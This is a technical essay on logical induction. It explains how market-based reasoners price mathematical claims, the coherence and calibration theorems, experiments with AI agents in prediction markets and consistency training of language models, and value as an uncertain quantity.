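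An expert that must forecast everything can lose credit for what it knows. Suppose that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 1, while the odd-numbered bits look random. An "even expert" is certain of the even bits and gives each odd bit a probability of 50%. An "odd expert" somehow knows all the odd bits but gives each even bit a probability of 50%. They start with equal weights. After an odd bit, the odd expert has twice the weight of the even expert, because it gave the correct value twice the probability. The mixture's probability that the next even bit is 1 is therefore

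⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔

The even bit then restores the balance between the experts, and the cycle repeats. The mixture gives the even bits a probability of only two-thirds forever, although one of its two experts has never been wrong about them. A trader that bet only on even bits would pay 67 cents and receive a dollar every time, so an inexploitable market could not keep charging that price.

This example is not a counterexample to Solomonoff induction itself. If both experts are computable, the mixture also includes an expert that combines their knowledge. If the odd bits follow no computable rule, the odd expert is not in the mixture. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) found that the normalised version of the method detects any computable pattern within an otherwise unstructured sequence. This version rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add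 up to 1. Without rescaling, they may add up to less, because some programs stop producing output. The unnormalised version can miss even very simple patterns.

However, learning part of a sequence seems harder than learning all of it. If a program of k bits generates the whole sequence, the errors of Solomonoff induction add up to at most about 0.69k plus a constant. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) proved that for some patterns that fix only part of the sequence, the total error grows without limit, although very slowly. The squares of the errors still have a finite sum, so the errors approach zero. But their bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern, and they do not know whether a much better bound is possible.

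They did find a much better one for rules that classify inputs, provided the rules run within a fixed time limit. Their example is a program that tells black-and-white films from colour ones, which could be quite simple even though a realistic model of which films will turn up would be very complex. Solomonoff's guarantee is weak here because it depends on the complexity of both the films and the rule.

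A narrow rule can also become a full predictor by using the mixture's forecasts wherever it makes none of its own. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses this construction in a variant of Solomonoff induction whose experts can query the mixture they belong to. In the example above, such an expert would predict the even bits with certainty and copy the mixture's forecasts for the odd ones. Its weight would stay the same on odd bits and grow on even bits as long as the mixture was less certain, so the mixture's forecasts for even bits would have to approach certainty.

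Copying the combined forecast has the same effect as placing no order. Beygelzimer and colleagues had found a similar equivalence for bettors who stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Such a bettor acts like a full Kelly bettor with the belief

λ × own belief + (1 − λ) × price

At λ = 0, this belief is simply the price, and the bettor stays out of the market.

Full experts, which assign a probability to every sentence, can also learn partial patterns, but a market of traders lets every rule abstain without any special construction, and adding a trader that is good at an unrelated topic cannot spoil the result. Small experts have a further advantage for logical claims. A full expert would need consistent probabilities for all sentences, including a probability of 1 for every theorem, and no efficient program can compute them. A trader can correct one inconsistency without being able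 to remove the rest.

### Pricing in a pattern before the proofs arrive

Correcting inconsistencies would be of limited use if the prices of difficult theorems stayed low until somebody proved them. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem of provability induction rules this out for any sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write down efficiently. If Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of the nth sentence on day n, then

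Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

If an efficient algorithm can generate a sequence of sentences that the axioms refute, the market's price for the nth sentence on day n converges to 0 as n grows, however long the disproofs are.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose that the price of φₙ on day n is below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader can buy a share on one of those days, hold it until φₙ is proved, and then repeat this with a later sentence. It makes at least 10 cents on each share and never has more than 90 cents at risk. Its gains have no upper limit, so it exploits the prices, which is impossible in a logical inductor. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1.

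The full proof replaces the sudden decision to buy with a gradual one, to keep the trader continuous. Checking whether a proof has arrived may also take too long, so the trader runs each check for a limited number of steps and treats a sentence as unsettled until a check succeeds. This can delay its next purchase but doesn't put its money at risk.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove that it does so for every input. Running the program on a particular input n proves the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2". If this takes one day for the first input, ten days for the second, a hundred for the third, and so on, the proof for the tenth input takes a billion days. But the sentences are easy to write down, so once n is large enough, a logical inductor prices the nth sentence close to $1 by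 day n, long before the program finishes.

No trader has to work out why the program behaves this way. Some traders bet that it always outputs 0, and others bet that it never outputs 2. If they are wrong, they eventually lose their budgets as exceptions are proved. The trader that bets on "0, 1 or 2" keeps making money until those sentences are no longer cheap. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the prices to the opinions of the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received one unproved formula after another from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before finding a proof.

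The choice of the nth sentence on day n is fairly arbitrary. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form an efficient sequence of theorems too, so the theorem implies that the inductor eventually keeps up with two new sentences a day. The same reasoning applies to n² sentences by day n, or any other polynomial number. But the theorem gives no bound on how long any of this takes to begin.

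### Frequencies, and good prices with bad records

The slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but which one may be unpredictable. The best available price then depends on how often each output occurs. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if a proportion p of them are true and no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite selection with a different proportion. They proved that the price of the nth sentence on day n then converges to p.

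"Logical Induction" gives the example of digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the digits can't be computed in time. If these digits are pseudorandom, traders push the price of "this digit is a 7" towards 10 cents, as with the late digits discussed earlier. A trader that buys when the price is too low limits its risk by never holding more than one unsettled share at a time. When a proof settles a digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to $0 or $1.

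Provability induction is the special case in which p is 1, because any selection from a list of theorems contains only true sentences. A rule may instead find a weak pattern that doesn't determine whether any particular sentence is true. For example, if the slow program outputs 2 more often when some faster program outputs 17, a trader can bet on 2 only in those cases. The sequence is then not pseudorandom, and the trader would profit if all the sentences had the same price.

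These theorems show that prices will reflect a given pattern, whereas calibration is about how often sentences at a given price are true. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. If a logical inductor prices the nth sentence near 80 cents on day n for infinitely many n, and the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, then it converges to a value near 80%.

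The proportion of true sentences may never settle down. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a sequence in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a cluster is the claim that one remote digit of π is even, and each cluster uses a different digit. If the digits are unpredictable, 50 cents is the right price for every sentence. But each cluster contains about nine times as many sentences as all the earlier clusters combined. At the end of a true cluster, at least 90% of all the sentences so far have been true, and if the next cluster is false, the figure falls to about 10%. The forecaster's record therefore looks very poor on most days, although no efficient forecaster could have done better.

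In such cases the guarantee is weaker. The proportion of true sentences must keep returning close to the price, but it can spend very long periods away from it. Garrabrant and colleagues get a stronger result by considering only sentences spaced far enough apart that a fast program can work out whether each one is true before the next one needs a price. The average error on those sentences tends to zero. A related theorem shows that the prices in the clusters converge to 50 cents if the digits are unpredictable, whatever the record looks like.

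Good calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose 80% claims have come true too rarely can add some certain truths and price them at 80 cents too. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore proved a stronger property, which they call unbiasedness. If an efficient rule selects an infinite sequence of sentences, even by using their prices, the average price of those sentences will match the proportion that are true in the long run, provided the difference between the two converges. Someone who padded the 80% group with obvious truths would fail this test, because a simple rule could select only the obvious truths, which are all underpriced.

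### Every logical inductor can be written as a market

Garrabrant and colleagues produced their prices by running a market, but another algorithm might satisfy the same criterion without one. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, agent theory researcher John Wentworth argued that any logical inductor's prices could also have come from a market that includes every efficient trader.

The proof starts with the prices and a single trader, T, that fails to exploit them. Suppose that T buys three shares at 60 cents. Wentworth adds a balancing trader, M, that sells three shares at 60 cents. In general, if P stands for the prices,

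M(P) = −T(P)

The two orders always cancel, so supply equals demand at the given prices.

The argument so far works for any prices, good or bad, and the budgets are needed to tell them apart. If T is the earlier trader that buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day, M has to sell all those shares and eventually runs out of money, whatever its budget. If T can't exploit the prices, its gains have a ceiling. M's losses equal T's gains, so M can keep trading forever with a budget above that ceiling. To include all the efficient traders, Wentworth gives them budgets with a finite total and lets M balance their combined order.

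A comment on the post points out that the original algorithm has no such balancing trader. No other trader has to take the opposite side of TradingFirm's combined order.

The balancing trader also limits what we can learn from the theorem about how a reasoner works internally. Wentworth constructs M after the prices are known, giving it whatever trades make the market clear. Because M mirrors T's order at any price, the day's orders would cancel at other prices too, so the two traders don't explain why the price was 60 cents. The construction would still work even if the reasoner had reached that price by a method with no parts resembling traders. Similarly, a mathematician can write any sound recording as a sum of pure tones, however the sound was produced.

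Wentworth notes that simulating a market may not be the only way to implement a logical inductor, but the theorem shows that a market model is general enough to describe any logical inductor's prices. He hopes for similar results elsewhere and suggests using markets of subagents in many models that now use a single utility function, a numerical scale of how good each outcome is. Finding out whether a particular mind contains such subagents would require separate evidence about how that mind works.

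### Three AI agents in a prediction market

A logical inductor's market includes every efficient trader. An experiment with only a few traders gives some idea of how much this matters. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran thousands of small prediction markets in which three language models traded shares in the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a certain amount. The answer depended on three signals, each equally likely to be yes or no. No model was given all three, but together the models had enough information to determine the answer.

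The agents started with £1,000 each and took turns to trade. An automated market maker quoted a price and moved it after every trade. Galanis varied the number of rounds (three, six or nine), the difficulty of the inference, the starting price, the instructions and whether the agents could post public comments. The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets and twelve teams drawn from eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open-weight models.

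In the easiest version, each agent saw one of three signals, and the answer was yes if at least two signals were yes. All three were yes. The first agent should move the price to 75 cents, because there is a three-in-four chance that at least one of the other signals is yes. The second agent can infer the first signal from that price, combine it with its own and move the price to $1.

In the hardest version, each agent saw the other two agents' signals, and the answer was yes only if exactly two of the three signals were yes. Again all three were yes, so the correct answer was no. The first two agents each see two yeses and should leave the price at 50 cents. The third agent also sees two yeses, but it can work out its own signal. If that signal had been no, the second agent would have seen one yes and one no. It would also have known its own signal was yes, because otherwise the first agent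 would have seen two noes and moved the price to zero. The second agent would therefore have moved the price to $1. Since it didn't, the third signal must be yes, and the third agent should sell until the price is close to zero.

A 2012 theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky implies that fully rational traders would reach the right answer in all four versions of the experiment. The AI agents did so only in the easier ones. The table gives the median final price of the share that turned out to be worth $1, which was the "no" share in two versions.

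| Version | What the agents saw | When the answer was yes | Median price of the winning share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal each, all yes | At least two yeses | Almost $1 |
| Medium | One signal each, one of them no | Three yeses | Almost $1 |
| Hard | One signal each, all yes | Three yeses | $0.73 |
| Very hard | Two signals each, all yes | Exactly two yeses | $0.50 |

Across all versions the median was 91 cents. But a minority of markets ended with prices that made the wrong answer look almost certain, including more than 19% of those in the very hard version. More capable teams had fewer of these failures, though Galanis found no significant improvement in their typical market. Public comments, longer trading and instructions to plan ahead made no significant difference. Another 1,728 markets, in which the agents first read a summary of the earlier results, did no better.

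In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models found the right answer more often than the earlier models in the three easier versions. In the very hard version they failed about as often, but more of the failures ended near 50 cents and fewer were confidently wrong. Later models may do better. Experiments with people have found a similar limit. Most participants managed no more than about two steps of reasoning about what others know.

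Each of these agents had private evidence and had to infer the rest from other agents' trades, whereas traders in a logical inductor have no private evidence and all see the same price history. Galanis's agents also got a fresh £1,000 in every market, so reasoning badly in one market did not reduce an agent's influence in the next. The experiment therefore tests whether a few agents reason as economic theory assumes, and their failures don't count against Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems.

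A small market of capable agents may not bring the same benefits as a logical inductor. In the very hard version of the market with three traders and one question, the price could be right only if a trader drew the correct conclusion from a price that had not moved. The market rewarded that inference, but the agents had to make it themselves. If an efficient rule for such inferences exists, a logical inductor's list of traders already includes it, and an endless supply of similar questions would let that rule profit until prices reflected it. The small market has neither that list of traders nor that supply of questions.

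## What coherence the prices reach, and when

In the limit, a logical inductor's prices satisfy the laws of probability exactly. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the prices come close to satisfying them much earlier, along any sequence of sentences that a program can generate efficiently. This guarantee holds only from some unknown day on, so the prices on any particular day can be completely incoherent.

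### Every price settles down

For each sentence φ, the price Pₙ(φ) on day n approaches a limit, P∞(φ), as n grows. This result, the convergence theorem, holds even if the axioms never prove or refute φ.

Imagine a price that falls below 40 cents and climbs above 60 cents again and again, forever. A trader can buy a share when the price is low, sell it when the price is high, and repeat. The ban on jumps means that it has to do this gradually. It starts buying at 45 cents and has bought a whole share by the time the price reaches 40 cents. It starts selling at 55 cents and has sold everything by 60 cents. If it already holds h shares, its order is

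(1 − h) × B − h × S

where B rises from 0 to 1 as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, and S rises from 0 to 1 as the price climbs from 55 to 60 cents.

The trader's holding stays between zero and one share, so it can't make the ever larger purchases that the definition of exploitation rules out. It never has more than 45 cents at risk, and every round trip adds at least 10 cents to its cash. Its cash grows without limit in every plausible world, so it exploits the prices without predicting whether φ is true. The price in a logical inductor therefore can't keep swinging between these two levels, or between any other two.

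Convergence alone does not make the limits sensible. A market that priced every sentence at 50 cents forever would converge immediately.

### The limits obey the laws of probability

The limit coherence theorem says that the limiting prices form a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues rely on a 1964 result by the logician Haim Gaifman, which reduces this to three conditions:

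- If the axioms prove φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If the axioms refute φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

If a theorem's price settles at 97 cents, a trader can wait until the theorem follows from what the deductive process has proved and the price no longer rises above 98 cents. It then buys a share every day and gains at least 2 cents each time, like the earlier trader that bought "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. If the price of a refuted sentence settles above zero, the trader sells shares instead.

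The condition about sums matters most for sentences that the axioms leave open. Suppose the language has names for a series of coin tosses that the axioms don't constrain. Suppose also that the prices of "the first two tosses are both heads" and "the first two tosses are both tails" each settle at 25 cents, but the price of "both heads or both tails" settles at 55 cents. Every day, a trader can sell one share of the combined claim, buy one share of each of the others for 50 cents in total, and keep the 5 cents left over, because the two shares it buys are always worth exactly what it owes on the share it sells.

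These traders don't need to be able to tell when a price has stopped moving, which no program can do in general. For every possible starting day there is a trader with that day written into its program, and one of these traders starts late enough. The proof shows that such a trader exists without identifying it, so the theorem gives no information about how long the prices take to become coherent.

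One consequence is that if A implies B, the limiting price of A is at most the limiting price of B. This is the law that seemed to require certainty about unproved claims about π, even from someone who had not done the calculation. A logical inductor fully obeys it, and so becomes logically omniscient, only in the limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that limit coherence was not new, since the agent theory researcher Abram Demski had published an algorithm with this property in 2012. Limit coherence also allows terrible reasoning at any finite time. A reasoner could assign 100% probability to both "this program outputs 0 on input 7" and "this program outputs 1 on input 7" until the program finished running. If it then corrected itself, its limiting probabilities could still be coherent.

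### Consistent prices before the answers are known

The theorems about sequences show that such delays cannot recur forever. One of them, provability induction, shows that the prices of theorems get close to $1 before their proofs arrive. Others concern relations between sentences whose individual truth values nobody can predict.

The slow program from earlier always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For each input n there are three sentences, one for each possible output, and exactly one of them is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that on day n the prices of the nth trio satisfy

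Pₙ(output is 0) + Pₙ(output is 1) + Pₙ(output is 2) → 1 as n → ∞

If the sum kept returning to $1.05 or more, a trader could sell one share of each, one trio at a time, and keep at least 5 cents on every trio, as in the earlier arbitrage on "even" and "odd". Here, though, the prices have to adjust before the deductive process has proved anything about the input.

A more general theorem, affine coherence, covers any linear relation between truth values, provided that an efficient program can write the relations down and the numbers in them stay within a fixed bound. For example, there might be infinitely many groups of seven sentences, each with exactly three true sentences that are hard to identify. The prices in each late group will add up to about $3. A refutation may send one price to zero and a newly noticed connection may raise another, but the total will stay close to $3. Similarly,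 if one program's error message always means that a second program outputs 0, then the price of "the second program outputs 0" will eventually be at least the price of "the first program outputs the error message", minus an amount that shrinks toward zero.

Two further results tie these early prices to later ones. If, for all large n, the price of the nth sentence in a sequence reaches at least 80 cents on or after day n, then its price on day n is already near 80 cents or higher. Garrabrant and colleagues call this preemptive learning. The second result is that if the limiting prices follow a pattern that an efficient program can compute, the price of the nth sentence stays close to that pattern from day n onwards. Without this property, a price could be right on day n and drift away a week later.

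All these statements have the same form. For any margin, such as one cent, there is a day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n is within that margin. The theorems give no bound on N. Only finitely many sentences can miss the margin on their day, but one that somebody cares about may be among them.

### No guarantee for any given day

Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether the market meets the logical induction criterion. If someone takes a logical inductor and sets every price to zero on the 23rd day, or replaces the prices on the first trillion days with nonsense, the result is still a logical inductor.

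A trader can gain or lose only a limited amount on finitely many days, so changing the prices on those days cannot by itself turn limited gains into unlimited ones. However, a trader's later orders may depend on the altered prices. For example, a trader might buy as many shares each day as the price that some sentence had on day 1. If that price is changed from 40 cents to zero, the trader's orders fall from 0.4 shares a day to none. The proof handles this by writing the original early prices into the program of a new trader, which then places the same orders as the old one. The two traders' accounts never differ by more than a fixed sum.

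The logical induction criterion therefore gives no assurance to someone who wants to know today whether a conjecture is true. They also can't wait for a sign that the period of bad prices is over, because any finite record of excellent prices could be the start of a sequence that fails the criterion.

It would help to have a timetable, a program that takes any theorem and any margin and names a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no such program exists for any logical inductor whose axioms can describe computations. With a timetable, a computer could decide whether an arbitrary sentence φ is provable by running two searches side by side:

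1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. For each margin of 1/b dollars, with b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, look for a day later than the one in the timetable on which the price of φ is at or below 1 − 1/b.

If φ is provable, the first search succeeds, and the second never does because the timetable is correct. If φ is not provable, its limiting price is below $1, for much the same reason that the price of an undecidable sentence can't fall to zero. Suppose the limit is 93 cents. With a margin of 5 cents, the timetable names a day after which a theorem would have to cost more than 95 cents. The price of φ eventually stays below 95 cents, so the second search finds a later day when φ is priced too low to be a theorem. One of the searches always ends, so the computer could always decide whether a sentence is provable. That is known to be impossible for axioms of this kind.

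Each theorem has some day after which its price is good, and easy theorems may reach that day quickly, but there can be no general rule for finding the day. More computing power doesn't remove this obstacle, because the proof applies to every logical inductor.

### A ceiling on each trader's profit

Garrabrant and colleagues' own algorithm does permit one explicit calculation, though the result is in dollars and not in days. Inside TradingFirm, the copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b). The whole firm gains less than $1 in any plausible world, and the other copies together lose it at most $2. The copy's weighted gain must therefore be less than $3:

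2^(−k−b) × (gain of trader k with budget b) < 1 + 2

gain of trader k with budget b < 3 × 2^(k+b)

This limit applies to what the budgeted copy earns from day k, when it joins the market.

For the tenth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, the ceiling on earnings is 3 × 2¹¹, or $6,144. If it has found a mistake in the prices worth 10 cents a day, the mistake could in principle last for 61,440 days, or about 168 years. For the hundredth trader the ceiling is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars, which would take more than 10¹⁹ times the present age of the universe to earn at 10 cents a day.

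These figures are upper bounds. Many other traders may be exploiting the same mistake, and their combined orders can correct it much sooner. A trader can also speed up the correction by reinvesting its winnings. Suppose the hundredth trader stakes half its wealth each time on a theorem priced at 90 cents, and waits for the proof before betting again. Its wealth grows by about 5.6% per bet, so it would reach the ceiling after roughly 1,300 bets. If the proofs arrive daily, the market must correct the price within about four years of the first bet. Reinvesting helps much less if each proof takes a century.

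The ceiling also depends on how the programmer numbers and weights the traders. The first trader on the list has a ceiling of only $12. If the list orders programs by length, it roughly doubles in size with each extra bit, so a 20-bit program could be around position one million, where the ceiling has about 300,000 digits. A designer who knew which patterns mattered could put the relevant traders near the top, but there is only room for a few there. Replacing the weights 2^(−k) with 1/(k(k + 1)), which also add up to 1, would lower the hundredth trader's ceiling to $60,600.

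### Could a fixed list of prices pass?

The prices approach coherent limits, but if the market used those limits as its prices from the first day, a trader could, surprisingly, exploit it. The definition of exploitation still applies to these prices, even though no program can compute all of them.

The trader that exploits them works through every possible beginning of the series of coin tosses: heads, tails, heads-heads, heads-tails and so on. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends up to $1 on the next sentence. The prices never change, so it gets back exactly what it paid and never has more than $1 at risk. There are 1,024 possible results for the first ten tosses, and their prices add up to $1, so at least one of them costs less than a tenth of a cent. When the trader comes to that one, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares. In some plausible world they are all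 worth $1 each. With twenty tosses the figure is over a million, and there is no upper limit. (To keep its orders continuous, the trader caps the number of shares it buys, but the cap can double every day.)

In a real logical inductor the prices keep moving, so this trader cannot count on selling the shares it bought yesterday for what it paid. Still, it is odd that the limiting probabilities fail the criterion when the prices that converge to them satisfy it. This suggests that the criterion is too strict, because it restricts how prices approach their limits as well as the limits themselves.

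One way to relax the definition of exploitation would be to ignore brief spikes in net worth and sets of worlds with zero probability. A trader would then exploit the prices only if its net worth rose above every limit and stayed there in a set of worlds with positive probability. The fixed list is not exploitable under this definition. When coherent prices never change, a trader's gains and losses average to zero, weighted by the probabilities of the worlds in which they occur. A trader with limited losses therefore can't end up with unlimited, lasting gains across a set of worlds with positive probability.

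A more serious objection is that prices that never change can pass the test without having learned anything, so passing the test seems to show little about good reasoning. Whoever drew up the list must have known in advance everything the deductive process would ever prove.

The reply is that the criterion should apply to a method of setting prices, and the method should pass for every deductive process. A fixed list of prices cannot do this, because one deductive process might report that the first toss was heads and another that it was tails. A fixed price for "the first toss was heads" must be wrong for at least one of them, and a trader that waits for the report can then profit every day. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm already meets the stronger requirement. It takes the deductive process as an input, and its prices on day n depend only on what has been proved by day n. Researchers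 have also described an unpublished proof that a relaxed criterion and the original one admit the same methods when both must hold for every deductive process. If the proof is right, the exact strictness of the criterion matters less than requiring it to hold for every deductive process.

### The logic built into the market

Another objection, from Demski's *Market Logic I* (2025), is that the limit coherence theorem provides no evidence for classical logic or classical probability, because the framework assumes them from the start. Traders can bet on every Boolean combination of sentences, and every plausible world makes either a sentence or its negation true, so it is no surprise that their prices end up adding to $1.

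According to Demski, an earlier draft of logical induction got the same result through explicit exchange rules. The market maker would pay $1 to anyone who handed in a share of φ and a share of "not φ", which put the classical law into the market and made any pair that cost less than $1 an arbitrage opportunity.

A different logic would produce different prices. Demski reports that Sam Eisenstat, another researcher in agent theory, has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which accepts "φ or not φ" only when there is a proof of one side or the other. A share of φ and a share of "not φ" therefore need not be worth $1 together, so their prices need not add up to $1. Conditioning on "φ or not φ" restores the classical probabilities.

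Demski also sketches a market with no logic built in, where the goods can be anything with a price between zero and $1. The idea is to look for trades that are safe whatever the prices are. Someone with a certificate that pays out if tomorrow is rainy after a cloudy morning should always be willing to swap it for one that pays out if tomorrow is rainy, whatever the morning is like. The safe swap goes from the stronger claim to the weaker one, as implication does. Selling a good short behaves like negation. The seller receives the price of the good but has to set aside $1 as security, so the net outlay is $1 minus the price. Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, uses the same formula for "not".

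The proof of limit coherence still holds, but its conclusion, like that of the Dutch book argument, depends on which worlds count as possible. The market shows how a reasoner with limited computing power can come to obey classical probability, but it gives no new reason to think that reasoners should obey it.

### Training language models against small Dutch books

A logical inductor has to avoid exploitation by every efficient trader, and as a result its guarantees may take extremely long to start holding. Using a much smaller set of traders makes it possible to measure coherence in a finite system and to train for it. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) did this with language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the probability that a model gives to answering "yes" or "true" as its price for a claim.

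Dragonevskiy ranks traders by how many related claims they can combine. A trader at level 2 can bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim put to the model in two formats, such as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. At level 3 it can also use conjunctions or chains such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C". A model's score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee while buying and selling no more than one share in total. For example, if a model gives 60% to both a claim and its negation, the trader sells half a share of each for 60 cents in total and owes exactly 50 cents, so the score is 0.10. Testing a fixed level takes polynomial time, but testing complete coherence is NP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

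Before any training, Dragonevskiy measured four models and set a condition that the project would be abandoned if the median score was below 0.05 in all of them. The medians ranged from 0.000 to 0.024, so the condition was met. A later analysis of the same data showed larger problems that the medians had hidden. Comparing the Russian and English formats gave an average guaranteed profit of 0.151 on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.064 on the 7B version. The 7B model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but its median scores on comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths were 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.50.

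Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training on text can produce this kind of disagreement by itself. For example, a corpus might have two equally prolific authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Each favours a different style, and a question in either style has a 60% chance of coming from the author who favours it. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% in one style and 40% in the other. A trader can then buy a share in the claim at 40 cents, sell one at 60 cents and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data won't help, since the model already predicts the corpus correctly.

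The training method adds the best level-2 trader's profit to the model's training loss. In a first experiment with the 1.5B model, this cut the median score on negations to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained only on facts. But in two of the four runs, the model became less truthful as it became more consistent, and its accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that collapsed models could give 50% to everything, or give extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but didn't match the facts.

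The next experiment added an anchor, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims whose truth was known. The table shows results on new material for the original model and for each kind of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained with traders and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit on negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
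| Guaranteed profit across formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Guaranteed profit on transitive chains (mean) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

The model became more consistent about chains even though no trader bet on them during training. Training on facts alone had made it less consistent about chains. Eight of the ten runs with traders and the anchor met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability.

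In a further test with the anchor but no traders, the profit across formats was 0.137, no better than with facts alone, so the traders accounted for the improvement on this measure. On negations, the anchor alone reduced the median from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the traders lowered it further. The method also worked on a model from another family, Phi-3.5-mini, where the profit across formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061. On negations with a wording that had not appeared in training, that model's median score rose from almost zero to 0.005, still far below the 0.126 of the models trained on facts alone.

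Dragonevskiy also replaced the best possible trader with a small neural network that had to learn which bets were good. It could divide its stake among four genuine opportunities and four decoys, which were not labeled. By the end it put about 75% of its stake on the genuine ones, and the language model became roughly as consistent as it had with the best possible trader. This setup is closer to a logical inductor's market, where traders also have to find the patterns. The results were less reliable at 7B parameters. The score on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Four exploratory runs with different settings avoided the collapse.

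The experiments show that a finite system can become much more coherent within 1,000 training steps on checkable relations chosen in advance. They don't show whether this holds for other relations, and even on the tested ones a low score can be misleading. The untrained 7B model had a median score near zero largely because it gave almost every claim a probability close to 0 or 1. Dragonevskiy notes that a logical trader could not exploit someone whose beliefs about a flat Earth were perfectly consistent. Only the anchor moves the trained model towards the truth, a role the deductive process plays in a logical inductor.

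## The case for pricing value as an unknown quantity

A share in a claim is worth either $1 or nothing, but many questions have numerical answers. Garrabrant and colleagues extended their market to cover unknown numbers, and Demski later suggested treating value as one of them. On this view, an agent's values are expectations given by market prices, and there is no underlying utility function for the agent to compute. Traders make money by finding evaluations that are inconsistent with each other.

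### Expected values from the prices of yes-or-no claims

Garrabrant and colleagues call an unknown number of this kind a logically uncertain variable. It must be defined by a formula, and the axioms must prove that exactly one number satisfies it. "x = 0.5" qualifies, and so does "x is the output of this program on input 7", even if the program would take a billion years to finish. For simplicity, they consider only numbers between 0 and 1.

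To find the market's expected value for such a variable X, they divide the range into k equal steps and average the prices of k claims:

E(X) = [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/k) + … + P(X > (k − 1)/k)] / k

Suppose k is 4, and the prices of "X exceeds 0", "X exceeds ¼", "X exceeds ½" and "X exceeds ¾" are $1, 80 cents, 50 cents and 10 cents. They add up to $2.40, and dividing by 4 gives an expected value of 0.6. The method works because a larger X makes more of the claims true. Four claims give only a rough answer. If X were known to be 0.6, three of the four would be true, and the method would give 0.75. On day n the market uses n claims, which keeps this rounding error below 1/n.

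An average of prices between 0 and 1 always stays in that range. A more obvious method would multiply the lower end of each interval by the price of "X is in this interval" and add up the results, but this sum can leave the range because early prices can be inconsistent. If no trader has yet exploited the fact that X can be in only one interval, all four might cost 90 cents. The sum would then be 0.9 × (0 + ¼ + ½ + ¾) = 1.35, although X can't exceed 1.

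Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these expected values converge and, in time, behave as expected values should. For example, if the axioms imply that Z is always halfway between X and Y, the expected value of Z ends up close to halfway between those of X and Y. As with the earlier coherence theorems, this holds for sequences that a program can generate efficiently, and only from some unknown day on.

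Choosing between actions also requires conditional expectations, such as how large X would be if some event happened. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. On an early day, "φ and ψ" might be priced at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, which would give a "probability" of 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap the ratio at 1. They prove that the capped prices still form a logical inductor over the original axioms plus ψ.

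All this would suit an agent that already had a formula defining a good outcome and lacked only the time to compute it. Hardly anyone could write such a formula for what they care about.

### Values for events instead of whole worlds

Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that an agent doesn't need a utility function. The essay argues against a view that Demski calls reductive utility. According to this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a utility function gives every world a number, and a program can compute that number to any desired precision. The value of an event, such as rain tomorrow, is the average of these numbers over all the worlds in which it rains.

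One objection is that such a function has to work from the bottom up. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function must contain a detector that finds beauty in a list of quark positions.

Requiring a program also excludes some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of value for pressing a button, on any day, and −10 if it never does. A world can be written as a string of zeros with a 1 on the day of the press. A program can read only finitely many digits before it answers, and even a million zeros could be followed by a 1. So no program can return −10 for the world of endless zeros without also returning it for some worlds where the agent presses the button later.

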